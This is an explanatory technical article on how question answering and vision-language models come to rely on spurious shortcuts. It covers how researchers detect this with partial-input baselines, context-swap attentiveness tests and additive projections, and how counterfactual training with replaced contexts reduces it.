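# Counterfactual training for question answering: replacing contexts and perturbing tokens to remove spurious dependencies

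## How question answering models come to answer from part of their input

A question answering model takes a question and a context and produces an answer. The context may be a passage of text, several passages that a search system has retrieved, or an image. Developers train the model on examples that pair a question and a context with a target, the output the model should give. A correct answer should depend on both the question and the context. Since about 2015, however, researchers have repeatedly found models that score well on standard tests while making little use of one of the two, or that combine them by a crude rule such as counting shared words.

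Question answering takes several forms. An extractive model answers with a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage, by predicting where it starts and ends. The usual example is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), with more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. A generative model writes its answer freely. A multiple-choice model also receives a list of options and picks one. In visual question answering the context is an image, and early systems chose from a fixed list of a thousand or more common answers. Researchers score multiple-choice models by accuracy and extractive models mostly by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for words the model's answer shares with the reference answer.

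The second version of SQuAD added 50,000 plausible questions that their paragraphs do not answer, and the target for these is a no-answer label. An extractive model without this label must always return a span, so it cannot answer correctly when a question is paired with the wrong passage.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A model has a spurious dependency when its answer relies on something that predicts the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes spurious associations in causal terms, as those that come from confounding, such as a common cause, rather than from a direct or indirect effect of one thing on the other.

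The *VQA* paper (2015), which introduced a large dataset of questions about images, pointed out that "What color is the banana?" can be answered "yellow" without the image. A model given only the questions got 48.76% of the open-ended ones right. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported more such regularities in the same data. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, because people wrote the questions while viewing the image and seldom asked about things that were absent. Goyal and colleagues then collected, for most questions, a second similar image with a different answer. On the new test set, the accuracy of the best model of the time, trained on the original data, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and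 that of a question-only model fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. The model with access to images had evidently learned some of the same regularities. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes how models trained on data in which "white" is the usual answer to colour questions fail on black objects.

If a passage contains a single number and the question begins "How many", returning that number will usually be right, whatever the rest of the question asks. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, tested a similar case on DROP, a benchmark whose questions call for arithmetic over a passage. They cut each question to its first five words, so that a question about a falling population became "How many years did it", and ran trained models on the shortened questions. One model, MTMSN, still scored 30.3 F1 on passages with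 at most 12 numbers, where a guess is more likely to be right, compared with 16.7 on passages with more than 23.

The same researchers replaced the passage with an unrelated one and kept questions such as "which group is larger: households or people?" The model NAQANet retained 97.8% of its correct answers, while NumNet+ retained 22%. Guessing at random between the two named groups would retain about half, so the 55 to 60% that other models retained is weaker evidence that they ignored the passage than it seems. NAQANet's figure is hard to explain unless the model barely used the passage.

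Multiple-choice models can often pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BERT on three multiple-choice datasets and then blanked the question at test time. On DREAM, which has three-option questions about dialogues, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.1%, where guessing gives 33.3%. It fell from 64.7% to 51.0% on RACE and from 68.9% to 52.5% on MCTest, where guessing gives 25%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to word alignment, meaning that the right option tends to repeat words from the passage. Their other DREAM figures fit that account, since accuracy dropped to 33.4%, about chance, when they blanked the passage too. Extractive models have no answer options to match against the passage, and blanking the question on SQuAD cut F1 from 88.1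 to 12.4.

A blank question is unlike anything in training, so the model's response may reflect the strangeness of the input. Still, an accuracy of 57.1% is far too high to be an accident. The trained model has a usable rule that links the passage to the options, but blanking the question cannot show whether the model applies that rule when the question is present.

### Two different faults

These examples include two faults that need different tests and fixes. One is a missing interaction, in which the model answers from the question or the context alone instead of combining them. The banana model computes something like g(question), and the question-free multiple-choice model computes h(context), where the context includes the answer options.

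In a spurious interaction, the model combines the question and the passage in the wrong way. Typically, it finds the sentence that shares the most words with the question and takes a name, date or phrase from it. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example question "Why do these defections occur?" Word matching succeeds when the passage states that most of these defections occur because of economic or financial factors. It fails when the passage attributes "these errors" to the same factors, although the answer is the same. The "how many" rule is also a spurious interaction, since it takes the type of answer from the question and the number from the passage.

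Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found signs of word matching in BERT models they trained on five extractive datasets. They measured overlap as the share of the question's words that also occur in the context. With higher overlap, more of the models answered answerable questions correctly, though this may be only because such questions are easier. Fewer models recognised unanswerable questions as unanswerable when overlap was higher, as one would expect if shared words pushed a model towards giving some answer. Sen and Saffari also wrote a program that used only the first word of the question and returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. It scored 30.0 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 75.6 for BERT.

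Replacing the passage with an unrelated one can reveal a missing interaction, because a model with that fault may repeat its old answer. A model that counts shared words will probably change its answer because the overlap is gone, so the test won't reveal its fault.

### What a partial-input baseline can show

The oldest diagnostic is the partial-input baseline, a model trained on only one part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure as removing everything but the chosen part from both the training and test sets, training a new model from scratch, and testing it on the reduced test set. A score well above chance means the part carries information about the answer.

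Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested models on five reading datasets with only the question or only the passage, mostly by assigning the other part at random so that the architecture could stay the same. A passage-only model exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 synthetic bAbI tasks. In a test built from children's books, where the model fills in a missing word, a question-only model beat the full one on verbs, 55.7% to 52.5%. On SQuAD, by contrast, F1 was only 4.0 with the question alone and 14.8 with the passage alone, against 79.1 with both.

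SQuAD can pass the question-only and passage-only tests and still reward word matching. Feng and colleagues showed that such tests can miss a shortcut. Their counterexample uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence. Word A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, A with D meant neither, and so on through nine combinations. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, so a model that sees only one sentence stays at chance on a dataset made of these combinations. A model that sees both sentences can use this spurious interaction between the code words to score 100% without understanding either sentence.

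Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, write the input as two parts, x = (x₁, x₂), with y for the answer. A partial-input baseline is trained to predict y from x₂, while the model people care about is trained to predict y from x. Because these are different models, a high baseline score reveals a regularity in the data but does not show that the full-input model uses it.

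Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on an inference dataset where a model given only part of the input reached 70% accuracy and one given the full input reached 91%. They took 300 examples that a partial-input or simple word-counting model had got right and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. The full-input model followed the change in 76 to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It therefore used the premise most of the time, even though its training data allowed it not to. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) restates the rule that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists but not that models use it. Finding out whether a trained model uses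 the cue requires altering that model's input.

The large models that followed BERT and its relatives still answer from part of their input, but they can also draw on extensive knowledge acquired before they are tested on a benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of expert-level questions with images. It attributes such scores partly to wording that gives the answer away and partly to world knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) helps to separate patterns from knowledge by training a model on part of a benchmark's text, without visual input, and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which generates its questions from templates, this raised the score of Qwen2-7B by 17.9 points. The training helped little on MMMU, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice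 questions without the image, presumably in large part from knowledge.

In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 did better in most categories when the image was left out without notice than when the prompt said it was missing and asked for a guess. The paper takes this as a sign that the model exploits hidden patterns only when it isn't told the image is missing, but the instruction to guess might also explain the gap by changing how much effort the model makes. For text models, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, found that large models scored well above their free-text performance when they could reason after seeing the answer options, because they exploited information in the options.

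### Why training settles on the shortcut

Sen and Saffari ran two experiments to test how much reading their datasets require. In one, they replaced the answers to some of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same passage, then tested on clean data. In the other, they kept the training data unchanged and shuffled the order of the sentences within each test passage.

| Dataset | Correct labels | 50% random | 90% random | Original order | Shuffled sentences |
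|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 73.9 | 32.1 | 75.6 | 70.5 |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 58.7 | 38.7 |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 60.5 | 19.4 | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 30.2 | 2.0 | 60.1 | 48.2 |

All figures are F1 scores, and the three label columns cover only answerable questions. Sen and Saffari find SQuAD's score of 32.1 suspicious and infer that some of its questions are trivially answerable. That is plausible, but BERT may also have learned from the correct examples that remained. A tenth of SQuAD's answerable questions is still several thousand examples, the random strings form no consistent pattern that the model could learn, and BERT starts with a good deal of linguistic knowledge. Shuffling changes only the order of the sentences and leaves each one intact, including the one with the answer. A small drop therefore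 means that sentence order hardly matters, not that the model ignores the passage.

Lai and colleagues studied the cause more directly. From SQuAD they built pairs of examples that differ in whether a shortcut works. In one dataset, the hard version has a "who", "when" or "where" question worded differently from the passage, and the passage contains at least two candidates of the right type. The easy version leaves out the sentences containing the other candidates, so the question word is enough to find the answer. A second dataset has similar pairs for the word-matching shortcut. The construction is imperfect, since a hand check found that only 30 of 36 answerable hard questions required recognizing a paraphrase.

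BERT learned the easy versions of questions, which a shortcut can answer, faster than the hard versions. On the question-word dataset, it reached 90% F1 on its training data after 250 steps for the easy version and 350 for the hard one. To reach 91%, it needed 96 units of its last hidden layer for the easy version and 384 for the hard one. BiDAF, an older and smaller network, scored 69% on hard test questions after training only on hard questions, but 55% when 90% of the training questions were easy. With mixed data, performance on easy questions rose first. Lai and colleagues suggest that models learn the shortcut early because gradient descent adjusts them in whatever direction cuts the total error fastest. If the shortcut already answers nine questions in ten, the remaining errors do little to make the model learn anything else. Their evidence comes from two models and one kind of difficulty,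 paraphrase, but it suggests that adding more training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer could help.

### An example and its counterfactual

One way to get such examples is to make them from existing ones. A counterfactual input is a real input with a chosen part changed and the rest kept fixed. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) gives the example of a film review: "A real stinker, one out of ten!" becomes "A real classic, ten out of ten!", and the label flips. For question answering, the simplest change is to replace the whole context. The pair below takes a question from Lai and colleagues and gives it a passage that Elazar and colleagues used as an unrelated context for another question.

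| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When did Luther graduate? | When did Luther graduate? |
| Context | Luther entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. | Hypersensitivity is an immune response that damages the body's own tissues. |
| Target | 1506 | no answer |

A model that uses only the question gives the same answer in both columns, so it must be wrong in one of them. Training on both therefore penalises a model that has only learned to associate "Luther" and "graduate" with 1506. It does much less to correct a model that matches words between the question and the passage, because the second passage shares no words with the question and the model can predict "no answer" from the low overlap alone. Correcting that model requires a passage that still mentions Luther, Erfurt and a date but leaves out the degree.

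## Testing whether a trained model uses its whole input

The question about Luther, paired with a passage about immune responses, can be used as a training example or as a test that requires no training. It makes sense to run the test before choosing the training examples.

### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

Elazar and colleagues turned context resampling, the replacement of one example's context with another's, into a diagnostic that needs only a labelled dataset and the model's predictions. Suppose the part under test is the passage. The steps are:

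1. Run the trained model on the development set, which is labelled data held back from training.
2. Set aside every example for which the model predicts the default label, meaning the label that is correct when the two parts of the input are unrelated.
3. For each remaining example, keep the question and substitute the passage of another example, drawn at random from the same data.
4. Run the model on the new pair and record whether its prediction changed.
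5. Do this with five random passages per example and report the average share of changed predictions, which is the model's attentiveness to the passage.

The default label is "no answer" in reading comprehension, "neutral" in three-way inference and "not a paraphrase" in paraphrase detection. If a model already predicts "neutral", switching to an unrelated premise should not change that prediction, so an unchanged prediction would not indicate a fault. However, excluding these examples means the test cannot detect whether a model ignores the premise on them.

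Because of step 2, each model is also tested on a different set of examples. When Elazar and colleagues rescored the inference models on the examples the models had in common, each model's score on the MNLI dataset fell by about four points and the ranking hardly changed.

The test also assumes that a random pair is unrelated. Elazar and colleagues read 50 re-paired examples from each of ten datasets. The correct label had changed in 92% of the examples from VQA v2, the balanced set of image questions that Goyal and colleagues collected, and in 96 to 100% of the examples from each of the other datasets.

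### Why blanking the context is a worse test

Elazar and colleagues reject the simpler test of deleting the passage and checking whether the answer stays the same, because the model may be responding to the unusual input, as with the blank questions discussed earlier. A passage from another example at least resembles the text the model was trained on.

Experiments on vision-language models, which take both images and text, show how much the results depend on the way the input is removed. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gave several such models the option of answering "unknown". The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose it for 81% of images that were three-quarters noise, for 5% of images that were three-quarters black, and never when there was no image. Gemma 3 12B chose it in 78%, 9% and 0% of cases. A missing image provides the least information of the three,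 so these models were evidently responding more to how the image was altered than to how much information was lost.

In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) replaced mammograms with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey image, or removed them, and added "none of the above" to the answer options. The medical model Lingshu-7B chose that option only for the unrelated photograph. A researcher who had tested only blank images would have concluded that the model does not use the image.

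Their results also show why a refusal rate should be compared with the rate on unaltered inputs. When asked for the standard category that guides follow-up after a mammogram, Qwen2-VL-7B chose "none of the above" for 91.7% of the altered inputs, and InternVL3-8B for 91.0%. On real mammograms, Qwen2-VL-7B still chose it in 62.8% of cases, but InternVL3-8B in only 13.7%. Much of Qwen2-VL-7B's refusal rate on altered inputs therefore reflects a tendency to refuse regardless of the input. Step 2 of the attentiveness test controls for this by removing the examples on which the model had already refused.

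Researchers can also measure how unusual an altered input is. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a text's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability, and counts texts above a threshold as out-of-distribution. Replacement words written by a language model kept the text below the threshold. Models fine-tuned on the task also handled crude corruption better than off-the-shelf models, so blanking is riskier with a general-purpose model.

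### Attentiveness scores

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned twelve text models from the BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 families and two vision-language models, BLIP and ViLT. The text models date from 2018 to 2022. The table gives the lowest and highest attentiveness on each dataset, leaving out models that failed to learn the task.

| Dataset | Task | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | reading comprehension | 97.6–99.5 |
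| DuoRC | reading comprehension | 96.5–98.2 |
| NewsQA | reading comprehension | 98.9–99.7 |
| RTE | inference | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | inference | 97.8–99.8 |
| MNLI | inference | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP | paraphrase detection | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | paraphrase detection | 78.7–100 |
| VQA v2, image replaced | image questions | 63.6–65.1 |
| VQA v2, question replaced | image questions | 89.3–89.6 |
| NLVR2, images replaced | true-or-false statements about two images | 93.3–95.9 |
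| NLVR2, statement replaced | true-or-false statements about two images | 93.1–96.0 |

The scores on SQuAD 2.0 are high, but how much they show depends on what counts as a change. If any new span counts, an extractive model passes almost automatically, because it can hardly repeat an old answer that the new passage doesn't contain. The score is informative only if the model has to switch to "no answer". Elazar and colleagues describe their measure both as the share of changed predictions and as accuracy on the re-paired examples, and only accuracy requires this switch. Even then, a model that only counts shared words could reach 98%.

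MNLI is the dataset where the models clearly fail. The lowest attentiveness score, 46.9%, belongs to a version of T5 that had barely learned the task. Its accuracy was 60.9%, and the same architecture reached 56.4% when trained on the hypothesis alone, so it can't have gained much from the premise. The other eleven models had accuracies of 83.5 to 91.3%, but still kept between 18 and 36% of their predictions when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. In five of the six model families, the large version was more accurate than the base version but less attentive. For example, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 86.8 to 90.1% with size, while its attentiveness fell from 73.4 to 69.8%.

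On VQA v2, the models changed about 90% of their answers when the question was replaced and about 65% when the image was replaced. Elazar and colleagues describe the models as more attentive to images than to text, but by their own definition the models were more attentive to text. The 65% figure overstates how much the models ignored the image, because replacing an image doesn't always change the correct answer. In their hand check of 25 replaced images, the correct answer stayed the same for 4, mostly because the answer to a yes/no question was still "no". A model that examined every image carefully might therefore change only around 84% of its answers, although 25 examples are too few to estimate this precisely.

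### Partial-input baselines are a poor guide to attentiveness

Elazar and colleagues also found that high partial-input baselines were only loosely associated with low attentiveness. When the partial-input baseline beat always guessing the most common label by less than 10 points, the full-input model was nearly always attentive. When the margin was larger, attentiveness varied widely.

Some of their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They report question-only scores of 93.5 to 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, whereas Kaushik and Lipton had measured an F1 of 4.0 on the original SQuAD. According to a footnote in the appendix, the difference arises because the "question-only" input still contained a randomly drawn passage, with the correct answer inserted at a random position. A model can do well on this by finding the phrase that does not belong. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how far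 the question alone predicts the answer, and the combination of high baselines and high attentiveness in reading comprehension deserves little weight.

The inference and paraphrase datasets are clearer evidence for the same point. On QQP, which consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, models that saw only one question of the pair scored 74 to 79%, compared with 63.2% for always guessing the most common label, but the full-input models were still almost perfectly attentive. On MNLI, the hypothesis-only baselines lie between 56.4 and 61.7%, while attentiveness varies by 35 points. RoBERTa-large is an exception in the other direction on PAWS, where its partial-input baseline was no better than guessing, yet the full-input model kept 21% of its "paraphrase" predictions when one sentence was replaced. Sentence pairs in PAWS share most of their words, so a random pair may be unusual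 enough to make the model's response hard to interpret.

Partial-input baselines are still useful for detecting problems in data, including data written by language models. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that BERT classifiers given only the hypothesis reached 86 to 96% accuracy on inference datasets whose hypotheses were written by three large language models.

### GPT-3 and later models

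Elazar and colleagues also tested a 2022 version of GPT-3 that learned the task from its prompt. They gave it an instruction and up to nine worked examples (demonstrations) before the test item, split equally among MNLI's three labels.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Attentiveness on MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

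The demonstrations clearly improved GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI, but its attentiveness fell. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised MNLI's labels during training, which would help it on real pairs and mislead it on new ones. Memorisation would not explain why the model was attentive without demonstrations, unless the demonstrations prompted it to recall the labels. The demonstrations may also have made it less likely to answer "neutral", the default label, which would lower its score because a model that gives that label often does well on this test. Most of the fall came with the first three demonstrations, and attentiveness did not fall on RTE or PAWS, the other datasets for which the paper gives these scores.

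A model can also give the same answer after a swap because it relies on knowledge from training. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) paired hypotheses with random premises, so that "entailed" was never the right label. The language models it tested were more likely to predict "entailed" when they classified the hypothesis as true based on what they had learned in training.

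Newer and much larger models can still miss a swap. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), a Qwen3-VL reasoning model with 235 billion parameters detected only 35.6% of swaps to a completely unrelated image under one set of conditions. In the other cases, it continued as if the original were still there. Explicit instructions from the user made detection nearly perfect. The model could evidently tell the images apart, so it failed without instructions because it did not re-examine the image.

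An unchanged answer is only indirect evidence that a model ignored part of its input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image to identify "mirage" answers, which seem to describe an image but come from the text or from habit. It treats the comparison as a proxy because an output doesn't directly show whether the image contributed to it. A model might use the image to reach an answer it would have guessed without it.

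A changed answer does not prove that the model used the content of the changed input. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested thirteen vision-language models on 200 sentences, each containing a phrase with both a figurative and a literal reading. The models were told to label each sentence from its text alone. Adding an image of the phrase's actual reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and an image of the opposite reading changed 19.4%. Where the two images led to different labels, only 37% of those labels moved towards the sense shown. Most of the change was instability, but an attentiveness score would have counted it as attention.

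*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a control for experiments on counting questions. The main test replaces the model's stored representation of an image with that of a recoloured version in which the correct count is different. The control uses two other replacements: one from the same image, which should have no effect, and one from a version in which other parts are recoloured, leaving the correct count unchanged. If these irrelevant replacements change the answer about as often as the relevant ones, the changes are not evidence that the model uses the image's content.

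Counting answers also discards information about the model's confidence in them. Lan and colleagues asked models whether an object was present in an image, then blacked out the object and asked again. Most models usually still answered "yes", but the margin log p(yes) − log p(no), where p is the probability the model gives to each answer, had shrunk. A test based on the model's scores can detect this change.

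### The additive projection

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a test of this kind for models that take both text and images as input. Let f(q, c) be the score a model gives to a candidate answer for question q and context c. If the model does not combine the question and context, then f(q, c) = g(q) + h(c), so the question contributes the same amount in every context. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, say that two inputs interact when the score cannot be written as such a sum.

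To find out how much of a trained model is additive, one takes N examples, pairs every question with every context and records all N² scores. The additive projection of a pair is then

f̂(q, c) = f(q, ·) + f(·, c) − f(·, ·)

Here f(q, ·) is the average score of question q over all contexts, f(·, c) is the average score of context c over all questions, and f(·, ·) is the average of all the scores. The first two terms both include the overall average, so it has to be subtracted once. One equation in the paper has a plus sign before f(·, ·), but the algorithm, the proof and the worked example all subtract it.

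Suppose a model gives these scores to an answer:

| | c1 | c2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| q2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

For q1 with c1, the projection is 3.5 + 2.5 − 2 = 4, which is exactly the model's score, and the other three cells match too. Changing q2 to q1 adds 3 in either context, and changing c2 to c1 adds 1 for either question. There is no interaction, even though the score depends on both parts. (With the plus sign, the result would be 8.)

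Now suppose the model gives a high score only when q1 and c1 occur together:

| | c1 | c2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| q2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The projection for q1 with c1 is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The remainder, 4 − 3 = 1, is the part of the score that no sum of a question term and a context term accounts for. The other cells have remainders of −1, −1 and +1, so the remainders in each row and each column add up to zero.

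The projection is the best additive approximation to the model's scores. Hessel and Lee choose a term for each question and a term for each context to minimise the squared difference between the sums of these terms and the model's scores over all N² pairs. Setting the derivatives to zero requires the differences in every row and every column to sum to zero, and the formula satisfies this. Adding a constant to all the question terms and subtracting it from all the context terms leaves their sums unchanged, so the projection is unique.

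To measure performance, one computes the projected score of every candidate answer for each real pair, picks the highest, and compares the resulting accuracy with the model's own. Hessel and Lee did this for LXMERT, a 2019 vision-language model that chose among about 3,100 answers. On VQA v2, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%, so about 30 points depended on combining the question with the image. Always giving the most common answer scored only 23.4%, so the question and the image also contributed a good deal separately. On GQA, another balanced set of image questions, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%.

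They found almost no loss on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with an image. On one sentiment dataset, a model able to represent interactions scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a purely additive one. The additive projection of the better model scored 80.7%, so almost all of its advantage came from being a better additive model, not from interactions.

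The scores can contain interaction even when projection lowers accuracy only slightly. In the second table above, the projected scores are 3, 1, 1 and −1. If the model gives the answer whenever the score exceeds 2, it behaves identically before and after projection. Hessel and Lee note that when each part has a single yes/no feature, additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible logical functions. The two exceptions depend on whether the features are the same or different.

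The method also has practical limits. A sample of 500 examples requires 250,000 scores, one for each pair, and Hessel and Lee averaged their LXMERT results over 15 such samples. The averages include many pairs that would never occur naturally, and averaging over different pairs would give different results. The candidate answers must also be the same for every pair. An extractive model scores positions in a passage, and the fortieth word of one passage is unrelated to the fortieth word of another, so its scores can't be averaged directly.

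### Whether the interaction is the right one

A model that counts shared words passes both the projection test and the attentiveness test, because word overlap depends on both parts of the input together and a sum of separate terms for each part cannot reproduce it. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can be nearly perfect on their attentiveness test and fail elsewhere. The problem is even clearer with the code words that Feng and colleagues planted. The projection would reduce a model that relies on them to chance, and the large drop would look like proof of sound reasoning.

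Seeing where an interaction occurs can help a person judge it. If f is the sum of a question term and a context term, its derivative with respect to a question feature does not depend on the context, so differentiating again with respect to a context feature gives zero. Liang and colleagues therefore compute this second derivative for a chosen word and each region of the image, and highlight the regions where it is largest. In one example, the regions highlighted for the word "birds" were the birds in the picture. They also asked people to predict LXMERT's answers. People who saw only the importance of each separate part were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw the interactions were right 65%. Each group had only three people, so this is weak evidence that seeing the interactions helps.

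### Swapping a stored context

Some recent systems ask the model a question without showing it the context. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, present one called CLIK, which reads a document once and converts it into an adapter, a compact set of changes to a language model's weights. The model then receives only the question as input. To test whether the stored document matters, they asked each question with the adapter of a random, unrelated passage.

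Qwen3-4B can answer some of the questions without the context, so giving the same answer after the swap is not a fault. Its accuracy after the swap should be compared with its accuracy without any context, which is 18.4%. Zhong and colleagues also counted leaks, which are answers that used content from the unrelated passage. In another test, they gave the model two copies of a document that differed in one invented fact and counted how often it answered correctly for both.

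| System | Accuracy with the wrong context (%) | Leaks (%) | Both copies correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Passage in the prompt | 17.1 | 6.3 | 88.6 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 16.5 | 5.1 | 22.8 |
| SHINE | 17.4 | 5.5 | 34.9 |
| CLIK | 17.5 | 5.4 | 56.3 |

With the wrong context, all the systems, including the earlier adapter-making methods Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, perform similarly. The model without any context gets the ideal result because it has no document content that could leak into its answers. The wrong-context swap can reveal that an irrelevant document affects the answers, but a system that stored nothing would pass it perfectly. Only the paired documents show that CLIK retains far more of a document's content than Doc-to-LoRA does, and far less than a model with the passage in its context.

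## Replacing the context with an unrelated one

Ordinary training data contain only matched pairs of question and context, so a model loses little by ignoring the context when the question already suggests the answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how little. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The lowest average loss that any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both parts. A model that ignores the image can reach H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds:

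I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

In a hypothetical dataset, 90% of bananas are yellow, 10% are green, and the image always shows which. A model that ignores the image and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, while a perfect model has a loss of 0. More data of the same kind would not widen that gap, but context resampling does, by adding question-image pairs for which the answer suggested by the question is wrong.

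Elazar and colleagues use a simple version, which reuses the sampling step of their attentiveness test. For each training example whose label is not the default label, such as "no answer", they draw a context from another training example, pair it with the original question and give the new pair the default label. They then train the model on the original examples and the new pairs together. Other versions differ in where the replacement comes from, which part of the example it replaces, what target the new pair gets and how many pairs they add.

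### Where to draw the replacement

If the replacement context is drawn from the whole training set, it will rarely match the question by accident. Drawing it from the same batch (the examples processed in one training step) avoids loading more data and is nearly equivalent if the batches are random. Drawing it from the same topic gives harder pairs, such as a question about Luther's degree paired with a passage about Luther that does not mention it.

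Harder pairs seem desirable because a model can reject an unrelated passage without reading it closely. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 in *Know What You Don't Know*. They trained and tested three models on unanswerable questions written by people and on two sets made automatically. The best F1 score on the human-written questions was 15.4 points below the best on either automatic set.

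Ahmed and colleagues compared several kinds of wrong image. They fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions paired with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (for instance, another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. For the last three, the target output was a sentence declining to answer. In further runs, they removed or replaced some of these components. The first three columns of numbers below give the share of altered inputs on which the model still answered as if the image supported the question.

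| Training examples | Black image | Same-domain wrong image | Other-domain wrong image | Right image declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
| Right images only | 100 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Right and black | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Right and same-domain | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 53.8 |
| Right and other-domain | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 58.2 |
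| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 51.8 |
| Right, black and random wrong images | 0.0 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 24.0 | 48.4 |
| Right images with unanswerable questions added | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 | 56.8 |

All figures are percentages. An automatic judge scored the responses and overstated the rates of unsupported answers, according to a comparison with human labels. Most differences between rows are still too large to doubt. Fine-tuning on correct images alone made the original model much worse, since it removed what tendency the model had to withhold answers.

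Random wrong images worked as well as carefully chosen ones, although accuracy was 3.4 points lower in this single training run. About 85% of the random images came from another domain, yet the model did far better on same-domain swaps than one trained only with other-domain images (16.2% against 47.8%, where lower is better). The other 15%, about 900 pairs, may have been enough to teach the harder same-domain distinction.

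In the row for right and black images, the model could recognise the replacement without reading the question, so it learned to decline black images but still answered 91.6% of questions about wrong images. Passages from an outside source could have the same effect, because their style alone would predict the no-answer label. Replacements from the training set avoid this, since each passage also appears with a question that it answers.

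### Which part to replace

Counterfactual training should replace the part of the input that the model ignores. If the model answers almost entirely from the question, keeping the question and changing the context makes the old answer wrong. If a multiple-choice model instead matches the passage to the options, training should keep both, replace the question, and use a target other than the old option. Testing the model's attentiveness to each part separately shows which one it ignores. On VQA v2, for example, models responded less often to a new image than to a new question, so training should replace the image.

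Replacing the image is also more likely to produce a wrong label than replacing the question. In the hand check described earlier, all four VQA v2 pairs whose correct answer stayed the same had a new image.

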